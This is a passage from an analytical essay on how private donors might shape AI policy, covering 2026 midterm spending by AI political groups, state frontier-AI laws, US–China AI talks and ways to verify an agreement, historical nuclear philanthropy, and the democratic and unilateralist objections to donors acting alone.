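Most of the gaps arise because the counts have different dates and include different groups. Leading the Future spent about $8.1 million, which leaves $13.2 million of Sledge's total for Public First. That matches Transformer's figure of more than $13 million for Public First's Democratic arm. Adding $3.3 million from a committee funded by the crypto executive Chris Larsen and $2.5 million from one backed by AI workers gives about $19 million for Bores. The $15 million figure for Public First may include spending by its nonprofit that did not count as election spending.

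Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, but none of these counts includes Bloomberg's money for Lasher. With his money included, the two sides spent almost the same amount, about $18 million and $19 million.

It is hard to say what any of this money did. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning was 10% when Leading the Future entered the race and 31% the day before the vote. The attacks brought him national coverage and may have helped him, but his chances might have risen faster without them.

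The victory also reduced Leading the Future's own support. Public First said it raised $20 million in ten days around the vote, which its organisers attributed to anger at the industry's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after heavy opposition from OpenAI's employees. In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

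### What Musk and the crypto industry bought

Elon Musk spent over $445 million in the same elections, almost four times as much as the two AI networks together. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that $205 million of this went on a failed attempt to elect Ken Paxton as a senator for Texas. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, puts Musk's spending on Texas Republicans in general at about $224 million. Democrats won nearly every statewide race in Texas.

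The crypto industry spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, and he lost by almost four points. It spent $64 million against him in 2026, when he ran for the state's other seat, and he won by about four points. The second result suggests that the national mood mattered more than the money in his 2024 defeat. Trump carried Ohio easily that year, whereas voters in 2026 were angry with the Republicans.

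Crypto money may still have influenced policy. White writes that after the 2024 election, crypto-friendly politicians proposed or passed legislation the industry had drafted, though Trump's support for crypto could also explain this. CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* reports that even Brown softened his position before winning in 2026, conceding that crypto had a role in the economy.

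But the industry did not get the main law it wanted, which would set rules for crypto markets. IBTimes UK's *'They're F\*\*ked'* reports that this bill stalled in September, short of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Senator Elizabeth Warren, one of the industry's most persistent critics, is now expected to lead the Senate Banking Committee.

### What research finds about political money

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) pooled 49 field experiments. Its best estimate was that contact from campaigns, such as mail, phone calls and visits, does not change how people vote in general elections. It found some effects in primaries, where voters cannot rely on party labels. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) found that television advertisements had modest effects,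 which were larger in races for lower offices than for president. A donor's money should therefore have the most effect in close primaries and state races with little-known candidates.

It is harder to show that money changes how legislators vote. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed about 40 studies in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003). In three cases out of four, contributions had no significant effect on votes or were associated with less support for the donor's position. Most of these studies predate super PACs. Donors also often give to legislators who already agree with them, so even a positive correlation would be weak evidence that money changes votes.

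Money does help donors get meetings. In an experiment with 191 congressional offices, Kalla and Broockman (2016) had a political group ask for meetings between its members and their representatives. When the group revealed that the attendees were donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet them. A meeting can be enough to weaken a bill before a vote.

The threat of spending can also influence legislators who are never targeted. In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), Chamon and Kaplan model a group that threatens to fund a legislator's opponent. If the threat works, the group doesn't have to spend the money, so records of contributions show only a small part of its influence. Suppose a hostile campaign would lower a legislator's chance of re-election by five percentage points, and they think supporting an AI bill has a one-in-five chance of provoking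 one. Supporting the bill would then lower their chance of re-election by one percentage point on average, which may be enough to deter someone who cares only mildly about AI.

Legislators can weaken such a threat by acting together. A committee with $100 million could afford about 12 campaigns as expensive as the one against Bores. If 12 legislators defy it, all can expect an attack, but if 120 do, each faces a one-in-ten risk. An opposing donor can also promise to defend anyone the committee attacks, as Public First tried to do for Bores. That promise is useful even when the candidate loses, if other legislators see that they would have help.

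Nobody has measured how many legislators Leading the Future scared away from AI bills. Researchers could test for this effect by checking whether members who faced a close primary sponsored fewer AI bills after August 2025 than members who did not. The election probably made the threat less frightening. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members now fear voters on this issue more than they fear pro-AI money.

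### State laws on catastrophic risk

States have passed the main US laws on catastrophic AI risk, and those laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Safety plan | Large frontier developers must publish and follow one | The same |
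| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Illinois followed with its own frontier AI law in 2026.

Anthropic endorsed California's bill before it passed. Trade groups funded by technology companies opposed it, as they had opposed a stronger bill by the same author, Wiener, that the governor vetoed in 2024. In New York, the industry lobbied the governor after the legislature passed the RAISE Act, and she negotiated changes that cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million. That is trivial for a company with billions in revenue, so these laws work mainly by embarrassing companies and by informing officials through the reports.

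The industry has not always won. In May 2026, a technology trade group asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Colorado, however, replaced much of its 2024 AI law with weaker duties to notify people while Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department were suing to block it. Lawsuits are therefore another way to use money to influence policy, though Colorado's 2024 law was mainly about discrimination.

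The White House stopped a Utah AI bill by writing that it was "categorically opposed" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after the White House letter. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by more than two to one, so backing AI regulation evidently did not ruin his standing with Republican voters.

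State campaigns suit a donor with little time, because a bill can pass within months and a few specialists can make a difference to a small legislature. State laws can also influence what companies do elsewhere, since a developer will rarely write a separate safety plan for each state. But Congress could override those laws.

### The fight over a federal law

Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. A federal ceiling would stop states from requiring more than Congress does, while a floor would set a minimum that states could exceed. If Congress required an audit every two years and New York required one every year, New York's rule would still apply under a floor but not under a ceiling.

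The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration judged onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the industry still needed Congress or the courts to override those laws.

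In June 2026, two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, required twice-yearly audits of the largest developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer groups opposed it, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

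In July the pair introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. It would still stop states from adding duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the subjects of the California and New York laws.

After the election, Trahan proposed making the federal law a minimum standard for states instead of a maximum. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that her outline of 19 November would keep any state law that is more protective. Obernolte had not agreed by the end of the month. Trahan's new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

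Both sides repeated their arguments at a debate in Washington on 1 December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group that lost in Connecticut, said conflicting state rules burden small businesses the most. Fiefia responded to the idea of a freeze by saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI", but he accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

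A donor worried mainly about catastrophe might therefore accept a ceiling on state laws if the federal law were strong enough. Mandatory audits and a federal power to halt dangerous releases would do more than fifty state laws that only require disclosure. A weak federal law with a ceiling would be worse than no federal law, because it would stop states from responding to the next incident.

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but with 56 senators they will need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required for most bills. Overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members. Public First needs a bill to pass every stage, while Leading the Future can succeed by blocking it at any one of them.

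One way around a veto is to attach a measure to a bill the president wants to sign. In November, members of both parties tried to attach limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. More than two dozen House members have formed a group to write AI legislation and advise Congress after incidents. Paying for experts to help them would cost much less than another contested primary.

### Does the money mainly serve one AI company against another?

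Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit, while OpenAI's president is one of the largest donors to Leading the Future. Critics can reasonably see the contest as two companies fighting for rules that suit them. Public First's demands could help Anthropic, which already lets in outside evaluators on broader terms than OpenAI does, so it would have less to change. Anthropic also wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back some of its competitors.

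Anthropic replies that it is asking for rules that would bind itself. In a statement about its second gift, Anthropic (2026) called for compulsory tests and independent evaluation of models that pose catastrophic risks, and for the government to have the power to slow or block their release. It also barred the use of either gift in elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that the company disclosed this restriction only after Transformer asked whether Anthropic's gift complied with the ban on political donations by government contractors.

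The restriction on Anthropic's gift limits campaign spending less than it seems to, because the gift raises the amount that Public First's nonprofit can spend on campaigns with other donors' money. Lawyers usually assume that a 501(c)(4) organisation may spend just under half of its money on campaigns. If the nonprofit spent Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it could therefore spend almost as much from other donors on elections.

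The company's rules would not obviously crush smaller competitors, though fixed costs would weigh more heavily on them. If an audit cost $5 million a year, it would take 5% of the revenue of a start-up that earned $100 million, but only 0.01% of OpenAI's $50 billion. The California law avoids much of this problem by placing its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, including both Anthropic and OpenAI.

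Public First has donors other than Anthropic, but its nonprofit does not have to name them, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its money comes from people who own Anthropic shares. A donor with no stake in an AI company could help by giving openly and by asking Public First to back at least one rule that Anthropic opposes.

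## Can one person help governments reach an agreement?

Even a strict US law would not bind developers in China, who could catch up with paused American companies within months. People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, whoever built it, therefore see an agreement between states as the only adequate protection. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that nothing like current methods can make a superintelligence safe, so careful companies and well-spent grants only delay the disaster.

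Someone who thinks the problem is hard but solvable can aim for a shorter delay. Todd doubts that an indefinite pause is feasible or even desirable. He thinks one extra year, taken when AI begins to speed up its own development, could greatly reduce the risk, and that spreading the resulting progress over ten years, instead of the 3–12 months it might otherwise take, would be even better. But even such a slowdown would have to include China.

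Whether China would join an agreement depends partly on what its leaders think the winner of an AI race would get. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* describes the contest as "a race to determine which nation superintelligence gets first". A government that believed this would want to stop even if it were ahead, but one that expected the winner to dominate the world would agree to stop only if it could be sure the other side had stopped too. Todd thinks China has more reason than the United States to accept a slowdown because it is behind, but it might also fear that a slowdown would keep it behind. He suggests a "grand bargain" in which countries share the benefits of AI and promise not to rush ahead of one another.

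### What an agreement would limit and verify

MIRI researchers published a draft treaty in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and well below what recent frontier models used. It would also require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed of about 10^15 calculations a second each would take about five years to reach the limit, so a cluster small enough to go unmonitored could not break the rule quickly.

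A fixed limit on computing power becomes weaker as researchers find more efficient methods. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two thirds every year, then after three years a run at the limit would achieve as much as a run 27 times as large does today. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts research on better methods. This is much more intrusive than counting chips, and it would require governments to ban work that a few people could do in a private office.

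| What inspectors need to know | How they could find out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Sales records, site visits and timed signals | Chips made or hidden outside the system |
| What large clusters are doing | Saved records of training, with random checks | Owners fear that inspectors will steal secrets |
| Whether researchers are finding banned methods | Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | The work may need few chips |

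Timed signals work because data travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a message within five milliseconds, it cannot be more than 500 kilometres away. The chip needs a secret key that its owner cannot copy, or a computer somewhere else could answer for it.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips are being used for. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would hand over a record of the run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether they got the same fingerprints. Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. If a country with 100,000 chips used 1% of them for a banned run, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip used in that run. This works only if the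 inspectors know about all 100,000 chips.

### What private money did about nuclear weapons

In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist who had made his fortune in American steel and railways, offered to pay for the guests' travel and put them up in Pugwash, the Nova Scotia village where he was born. Twenty-two people from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, came in July 1957. The meeting cost Eaton little more than the travel and a few days' hospitality.

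Governments took six years to sign a treaty connected with these meetings. At a Pugwash conference in 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested placing sealed earthquake sensors on each other's territory to detect underground nuclear tests. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted a few sensors in principle, but the governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Their 1963 treaty therefore banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside, but not underground tests.

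In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista credits contacts of this kind with giving Soviet scientists information and arguments that they took to their own leaders, on missile defence as well as nuclear testing. He also finds that the scientists' influence depended on their access to those leaders. The Cuban missile crisis and public fear of radioactive fallout were at least as important to the timing of the 1963 treaty. Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, 38 years after Eaton hosted its first conference.

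Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, got a concrete result much sooner. In January 2001 he and former senator Sam Nunn founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), and Turner pledged $250 million over five years. Nineteen months later, a convoy removed 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for at least two bombs, from a poorly guarded institute near Belgrade. The US government wanted the uranium out, but the host country wanted the institute's nuclear waste cleaned up in return, and the US government lacked the authority to pay for that. NTI promised $5 million for the cleanup. Philipp Bleek's *Project Vinca* (2003) concludes that Washington needed its own programme for removing such material, and the Energy Department started one in 2004.

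Warren Buffett's gift took longer to produce results. In 2006 he backed an NTI offer of $50 million for an international bank of reactor fuel, so that countries would have less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs. The offer worked much like an assurance contract, because NTI would pay only if governments added $100 million within two years. They needed an extra year. The International Atomic Energy Agency approved the bank in 2010, Kazakhstan agreed to host it in 2015, and the first fuel arrived in October 2019, 13 years after the offer.

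The fuel bank shows that a private gift can bring in twice its value in public money. The evidence that the bank slowed the spread of nuclear weapons is weaker, since it has no publicly known customers and Iran continued to enrich uranium. Some developing countries also suspected that rich countries wanted to take away their right to make fuel.

A less famous case is more encouraging when time is short. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to monitor nuclear test sites. By July, privately funded American seismologists were taking measurements near the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. The experiment showed that Soviet leaders would let foreigners and their instruments near a secret site. The following year the United States and the Soviet Union signed a missile treaty with on-site inspections, though the experiment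 did not cause it. The monitoring began within weeks because the equipment existed and Mikhail Gorbachev already wanted to stop testing.

### Talks between American and Chinese scientists

The closest counterpart to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in England in October 2023. Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao are regular participants. In Beijing in March 2024, they and others agreed on several "red lines". One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In Venice that September, participants called on governments to prepare for emergencies and support research on verification.

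The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue may have helped, but officials from both countries had also met, and neither president had much to lose by agreeing.

A donor can easily afford more of these meetings, since each would cost $400,000 if 40 people attended at $10,000 each. It is harder to recruit people who can talk to their own leaders, and scientists without that access may agree with one another and change nothing. Regular meetings also help participants learn whom to trust before an emergency, and a donor cannot buy that trust once an emergency has begun.

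### Paying for verification research

Money could help more with verification, because much of the work is ordinary engineering. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several of these at once. But many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested against attempts to break them.

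The Survival and Flourishing Fund has run a grant round for chips that can prove compliance with agreed rules, and RAND studies verification. The field is still small. A donor could employ 50 more engineers for $10 million a year, at $200,000 each. Prizes would also work unusually well here because the donor can define success clearly. A team would win if it moved a chip or hid a training run without the monitors noticing.

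A larger grant could pay for a trial like the one in Kazakhstan. A cluster of 1,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $30 million. American and Chinese engineers could take turns cheating and inspecting in a country that both governments accept. Even if the trial failed, negotiators would learn which promises they could not check.

Inspectors could visit known data centres within months if governments let them in, but chips with new security features would take years to design and manufacture, and the old ones would remain in use. If the new chips took four years, the chance of finishing before the deadline would be 66% if the deadline had a 10% chance of arriving each year, but only 6% if it had a 50% chance. A donor who expects transformative AI soon should start with devices and procedures that work on existing chips.

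### What governments did in 2026

The official US–China talks on AI grew out of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out controls on chip exports. The two sides also held their first AI dialogue during that round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

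Trump and Xi accepted the idea within a week. The White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The two leaders also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). No donor could have arranged this in six days, because only governments can promise to warn each other. But it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

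In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says the channel still needs each government to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on a threshold and appoint technical staff. Without mandatory reporting, a government might not learn of incidents like Gemini's hacks in time to warn anyone. A donor could pay experts in both countries to draft a common definition of a serious incident and test it on past cases.

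Before the leaders met again in November, Bessent said he expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not commit to limiting the pace of development, as The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS* notes. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department, the Treasury, had helped write the rule.

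At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, while Trump rejected "globalist regulation" in his speech (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*). The next day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Trump also announced that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or dates.

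None of these steps limits what either country may train. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said on a Council on Foreign Relations panel quoted by VOA that September's results might be close to the most that relations now allow. But Trump, who was reluctant to add guardrails in September, was promising joint ones two months later. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in December. That meeting would give officials an early chance to put something in writing.

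Besides providing a channel, a president could trade access to chips for inspections, open American data centres to foreign inspectors under an agreement, and order intelligence agencies to look for hidden data centres. Export controls are among the strongest bargaining tools the United States has, so leaving them out made the September deal easier to reach but weaker. Their value may fall with time. Bessent says China has ordered few of the chips it may still buy because it is building its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chips made in China would also be harder for foreigners to count.

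A president's power to make agreements is also limited. A formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, the same share needed to override a veto, so it too would depend on Republican votes. An executive agreement avoids that vote, but the next president could drop it. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the economist Guo Shan argues that the midterms reduced Trump's ability to deliver what he promises China. That may matter less for AI than for trade, since many Democrats already want stricter rules for AI companies.

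Leaders of smaller countries can also help. Todd wants Britain, Japan, South Korea and others to develop enough expertise to test American models and press for stronger safety measures. The Netherlands has more direct influence because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

### How private diplomacy can fail

The Logan Act of 1799 forbids Americans to negotiate with a foreign government without US permission if they intend to influence its dispute with the United States or defeat US policies. The penalty is up to three years in prison. Prosecutors have brought only two cases under the act, the last in 1852, and won neither. Ordinary scientific meetings are therefore unlikely to lead to charges, but a billionaire who offered Beijing terms on chip exports would be taking a real legal risk.

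Other laws matter more in practice. Someone who lobbies in the United States at a foreign government's request may have to register as its agent. Export rules can require a licence before an engineer shares controlled chip technology with a foreign colleague, even in an American laboratory. The licence requirement could easily stop a joint verification project, so its funder should hire lawyers and talk to both governments before the engineers meet.

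Governments can also ignore a private peacemaker. In December 1915 Henry Ford chartered an ocean liner and sailed to Europe with a group of pacifists to try to end the First World War. Newspapers mocked the trip, Ford went home before the end of the month, and the war lasted almost three more years. He had money and fame but nothing the warring governments wanted. NTI succeeded near Belgrade because both governments already wanted a deal and needed someone to pay for one part of it.

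Eaton's reputation became a problem for the scientists he helped. He praised Soviet leaders, accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960 and wanted a more prominent role than the organisers thought wise. They looked for money elsewhere. In 1961 a Senate subcommittee published a staff report that treated the Pugwash meetings as an opportunity for Soviet propaganda. A donor with business in China would face similar suspicion today. Chinese scientists may need their government's approval to attend such meetings, and may be unable to say anything that departs from its position.

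The donor can reduce these problems by staying out of the negotiations, disclosing the funding and letting scientists whom both governments trust choose the agenda. China's government may still prefer another forum. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes China's foreign ministry as saying that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Trump, however, opposes global regulation.

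If governments are willing to make a deal before the tools to verify it are ready, negotiators could follow the example of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and start with what they can already detect. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips draws more than 100 megawatts, so it is hard to hide from satellites or from anyone who can read the electricity meters. Governments could limit training at these sites first. The agreement would leave out smaller clusters and research on better methods, just as the 1963 treaty left out underground tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which covers those tests, was not agreed until 1996 and has still not entered into force.

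## When is it right for one person to use such power?

Cyrus Eaton and Ted Turner were not elected to conduct nuclear diplomacy, but neither took a decision away from anyone. Governments could ignore Eaton's scientists, and they already wanted the deal that Turner's money completed. A billionaire who tries to settle how fast the world develops AI is harder to defend. Some critics would say the billionaire has no right to decide for everyone else, even if the decision is good. Others would say the decision will probably be bad, because people who act alone are often those who most overestimate the benefits of acting.

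### The democratic objection

The political theorists Rob Reich of Stanford and Emma Saunders-Hastings of Ohio State University have done the most to develop the first criticism, Reich in *Just Giving* (2018) and Saunders-Hastings in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022). Neither assumes that donors are selfish. Saunders-Hastings argues in *Plutocratic Philanthropy* (2018) that the influence of the rich can be undemocratic even when they use it for the public good.

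Their first premise is that a large gift gives the donor power over other people. In a 2022 Prindle Institute interview, Emma Saunders-Hastings describes how the Gates Foundation offered money to states applying for federal education grants if they could show that their plans matched its priorities. The donor's preferences helped set policy for public schools, even though nobody took a bribe or made a profit.

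The second premise is that citizens should have an equal say in matters that affect them all. *Rob Reich Responds* (Reich 2018) applies this to public debate as well as to voting. Saunders-Hastings accepts that the case for democratic control is weaker when an outcome has little effect on people who did not choose it. That exception hardly applies to AI policy, because a catastrophe would kill people who had never used AI, and a slowdown could delay cures that other people are waiting for.

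Third, unlike senators and companies, donors answer to almost nobody. Reich points out in Stanford News' *Stanford scholar addresses the problems with philanthropy* that nobody can vote out a foundation and no competitor can put it out of business. Saunders-Hastings adds that rich people don't need to corrupt politics if they can bypass it (quoted in Reckhow 2023, *Emma Saunders-Hastings*).

The last premise is that tax relief makes the public share the cost. Carver (2020), in *State-Sponsored Empire Building*, calculates that Bill Gates avoids about $370 million in income tax for every $1 billion he gives away. Congress has since limited the relief for the highest earners to 35% of a gift from 2026, but they still get more than anyone else. Someone taxed at 20% gets back only $200 on a $1,000 gift.

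Reich concludes that the public should respond to large donors with scrutiny instead of gratitude, but he does not conclude that the state should ban their gifts. He also argues that using money well does not excuse getting it wrongfully, which matters for anyone who made a fortune by speeding up the AI race.

### What donors can say in reply

One reply is that governments neglect distant risks, and Reich largely accepts this. He calls democracy's bias towards the present "presentism" and describes foundations as society's "risk capital" (quoted in Pearson, 2019, *Book Review*). A foundation can pay for an experiment that might take decades to succeed, which few politicians or companies would do.

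This defence is weaker for a donor who expects transformative AI within two years, because a senator with a six-year term is planning further ahead. The donor can still argue that officials neglect unprecedented dangers, but by late 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast and Congress was debating audits. That argument is therefore stronger for technical research that few officials know how to commission than for a campaign on a question already before Congress.

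Donors can also say that they offset one another. In Boston Review's *Policy Advocates*, Paul Brest, a former president of the Hewlett Foundation, argues that foundation-funded advocacy has helped counter lobbying by tobacco and oil companies. He concedes that conservative foundations used the same freedom to promote deregulation, which large companies already had plenty of money to promote. He sees no workable rule for allowing one kind of advocacy and forbidding the other.

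Even a contest between evenly matched donors leaves other people with less influence. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Big Philanthropy Destroying Democracy*, Reich gives the example of a San Francisco tax to help homeless people. Two billionaires took opposite sides, with Marc Benioff supporting the tax and Jack Dorsey opposing it, and the public debate was largely about them. The two donor networks that fought over AI in the 2026 midterms may have offset each other's advertising, but they also helped choose which candidates and questions voters heard about.

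The strongest reply is that if every worried donor stayed out, the heads of a few AI companies, whom nobody elected either, would still be making decisions for everyone. A US law would be more democratic, but about 96% of the people it affected could not vote in US elections.

Saunders-Hastings, reviewing *The Tyranny of Generosity* by the philosopher Theodore Lechterman, argues that limits on philanthropy may not give citizens any more control where powerful economic interests have captured a government. Lechterman replies that donors may take on public tasks when governments fail, but should let the people affected influence and oversee the work and treat the role as temporary.

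Any donor can claim to be countering someone else's power, including those who want less regulation. The claim is most convincing when the donor makes powerful people easier to check, for example by funding independent evaluators. It is much less convincing when the donor wants to take over that power, for example by buying control of an AI company.

### Research grants, government staff and a secret campaign

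Open research is the easiest of these to defend. Anyone can read the results, criticise them or ignore them, so the donor has not decided anything on the public's behalf. The donor still influences which questions researchers study, especially in a field where one foundation supplies more than half the philanthropic money. A new donor can reduce the main funder's influence by funding good work that it has turned down. This fits Reich's argument, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013), that foundations can support democracy by spreading out decisions about which public goods to provide.

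Paying for staff in government is more troubling. A congressional office with no other AI expert may depend on the judgement of a specialist whose salary comes from a donor, and a donor who pays only for experts on catastrophic risk makes the office more likely to work on that risk. The member of Congress can still ignore the specialist, and voters can remove the member. The arrangement would closely resemble the Gates Foundation's offer if an office had to support particular policies to get the help.

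Saunders-Hastings suggests giving tax relief only for unrestricted gifts. A donor could apply the same idea to government staff by paying into a shared fund and letting each office choose its specialists and set their tasks. The fund would be more credible if some of its other donors disagreed about AI. It should still publish its donors' names so that reporters can ask about any pattern they notice in the appointments.

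A secretly funded campaign is the hardest to justify. Opponents cannot counter a donor they do not know about, and voters cannot take the donor's interests into account. Even if governments neglect the risk, that does not justify hiding who is paying. The tax premise does not apply, since political spending earns no charitable deduction, but the other three apply in full. The tax argument therefore counts against a research grant but not a secret campaign, which is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

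Some people have a good reason to stay anonymous. In 1958 the US Supreme Court let the civil rights group NAACP keep its members' names from the state of Alabama, because members could have lost their jobs or faced violence. An AI company employee who gives $500 to a campaign against their employer has a similar reason. That reason is much weaker for a billionaire, who can afford lawyers and bodyguards.

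### When any one of ten people can act

A donor who meets the democratic objection may still be wrong about what will help. Suppose ten well-meaning people could each take a step that would do harm, such as publishing a dangerous technique or founding another AI company. Each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging the step good. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one goes ahead.

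Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. If N people can act and each has a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 5%, it rises quickly:

| People who could act | Chance that someone takes the harmful step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
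| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

When many people could each act alone, the one who does may be the one who most overestimates the value of acting. That person can be sincere, and need not be reckless or vain. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom and colleagues, working paper, 2013) gives the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so. Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

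The formula assumes that people make mistakes independently. Ten donors who have all read the same forecast are more likely to be right or wrong together, so the chance that someone acts would be lower than 40%. But if the forecast is wrong, talking to one another may only make them more confident.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies, and the simplest is for everyone who could act to share their evidence and reasons. People who still disagree, or cannot talk, can treat their own optimism as a sign that they may be overestimating the benefit. A sensible bidder at an auction knows that the winner has probably overestimated the prize, and bids less to allow for it. Similarly, a donor can ask how good the step would look if everyone else who could take it had decided against it. In the paper's model, benefits are measured in units of a person's typical error. When two people can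 act, each should do so only if they estimate the benefit to be above 0.54. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

The third remedy is to leave the decision to a vote, an appointed person or the law. People may keep their own opinions as long as they do not act on them alone. The paper shows that even letting only the tallest person decide would remove the curse, because the chance of a mistake would fall back to 5%. Nobody would adopt that rule, but a vote or a regulator can also remove the curse and lead to better decisions.

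A weaker rule, under which the step goes ahead only if at least two of the ten judge it good, also cuts the chance of a mistake, from 40% to 9%. It would rarely block a good step that many people could take. If each of the ten had a 70% chance of recognising such a step as good, at least two would do so more than 99.9% of the time.

### When asking others does not work

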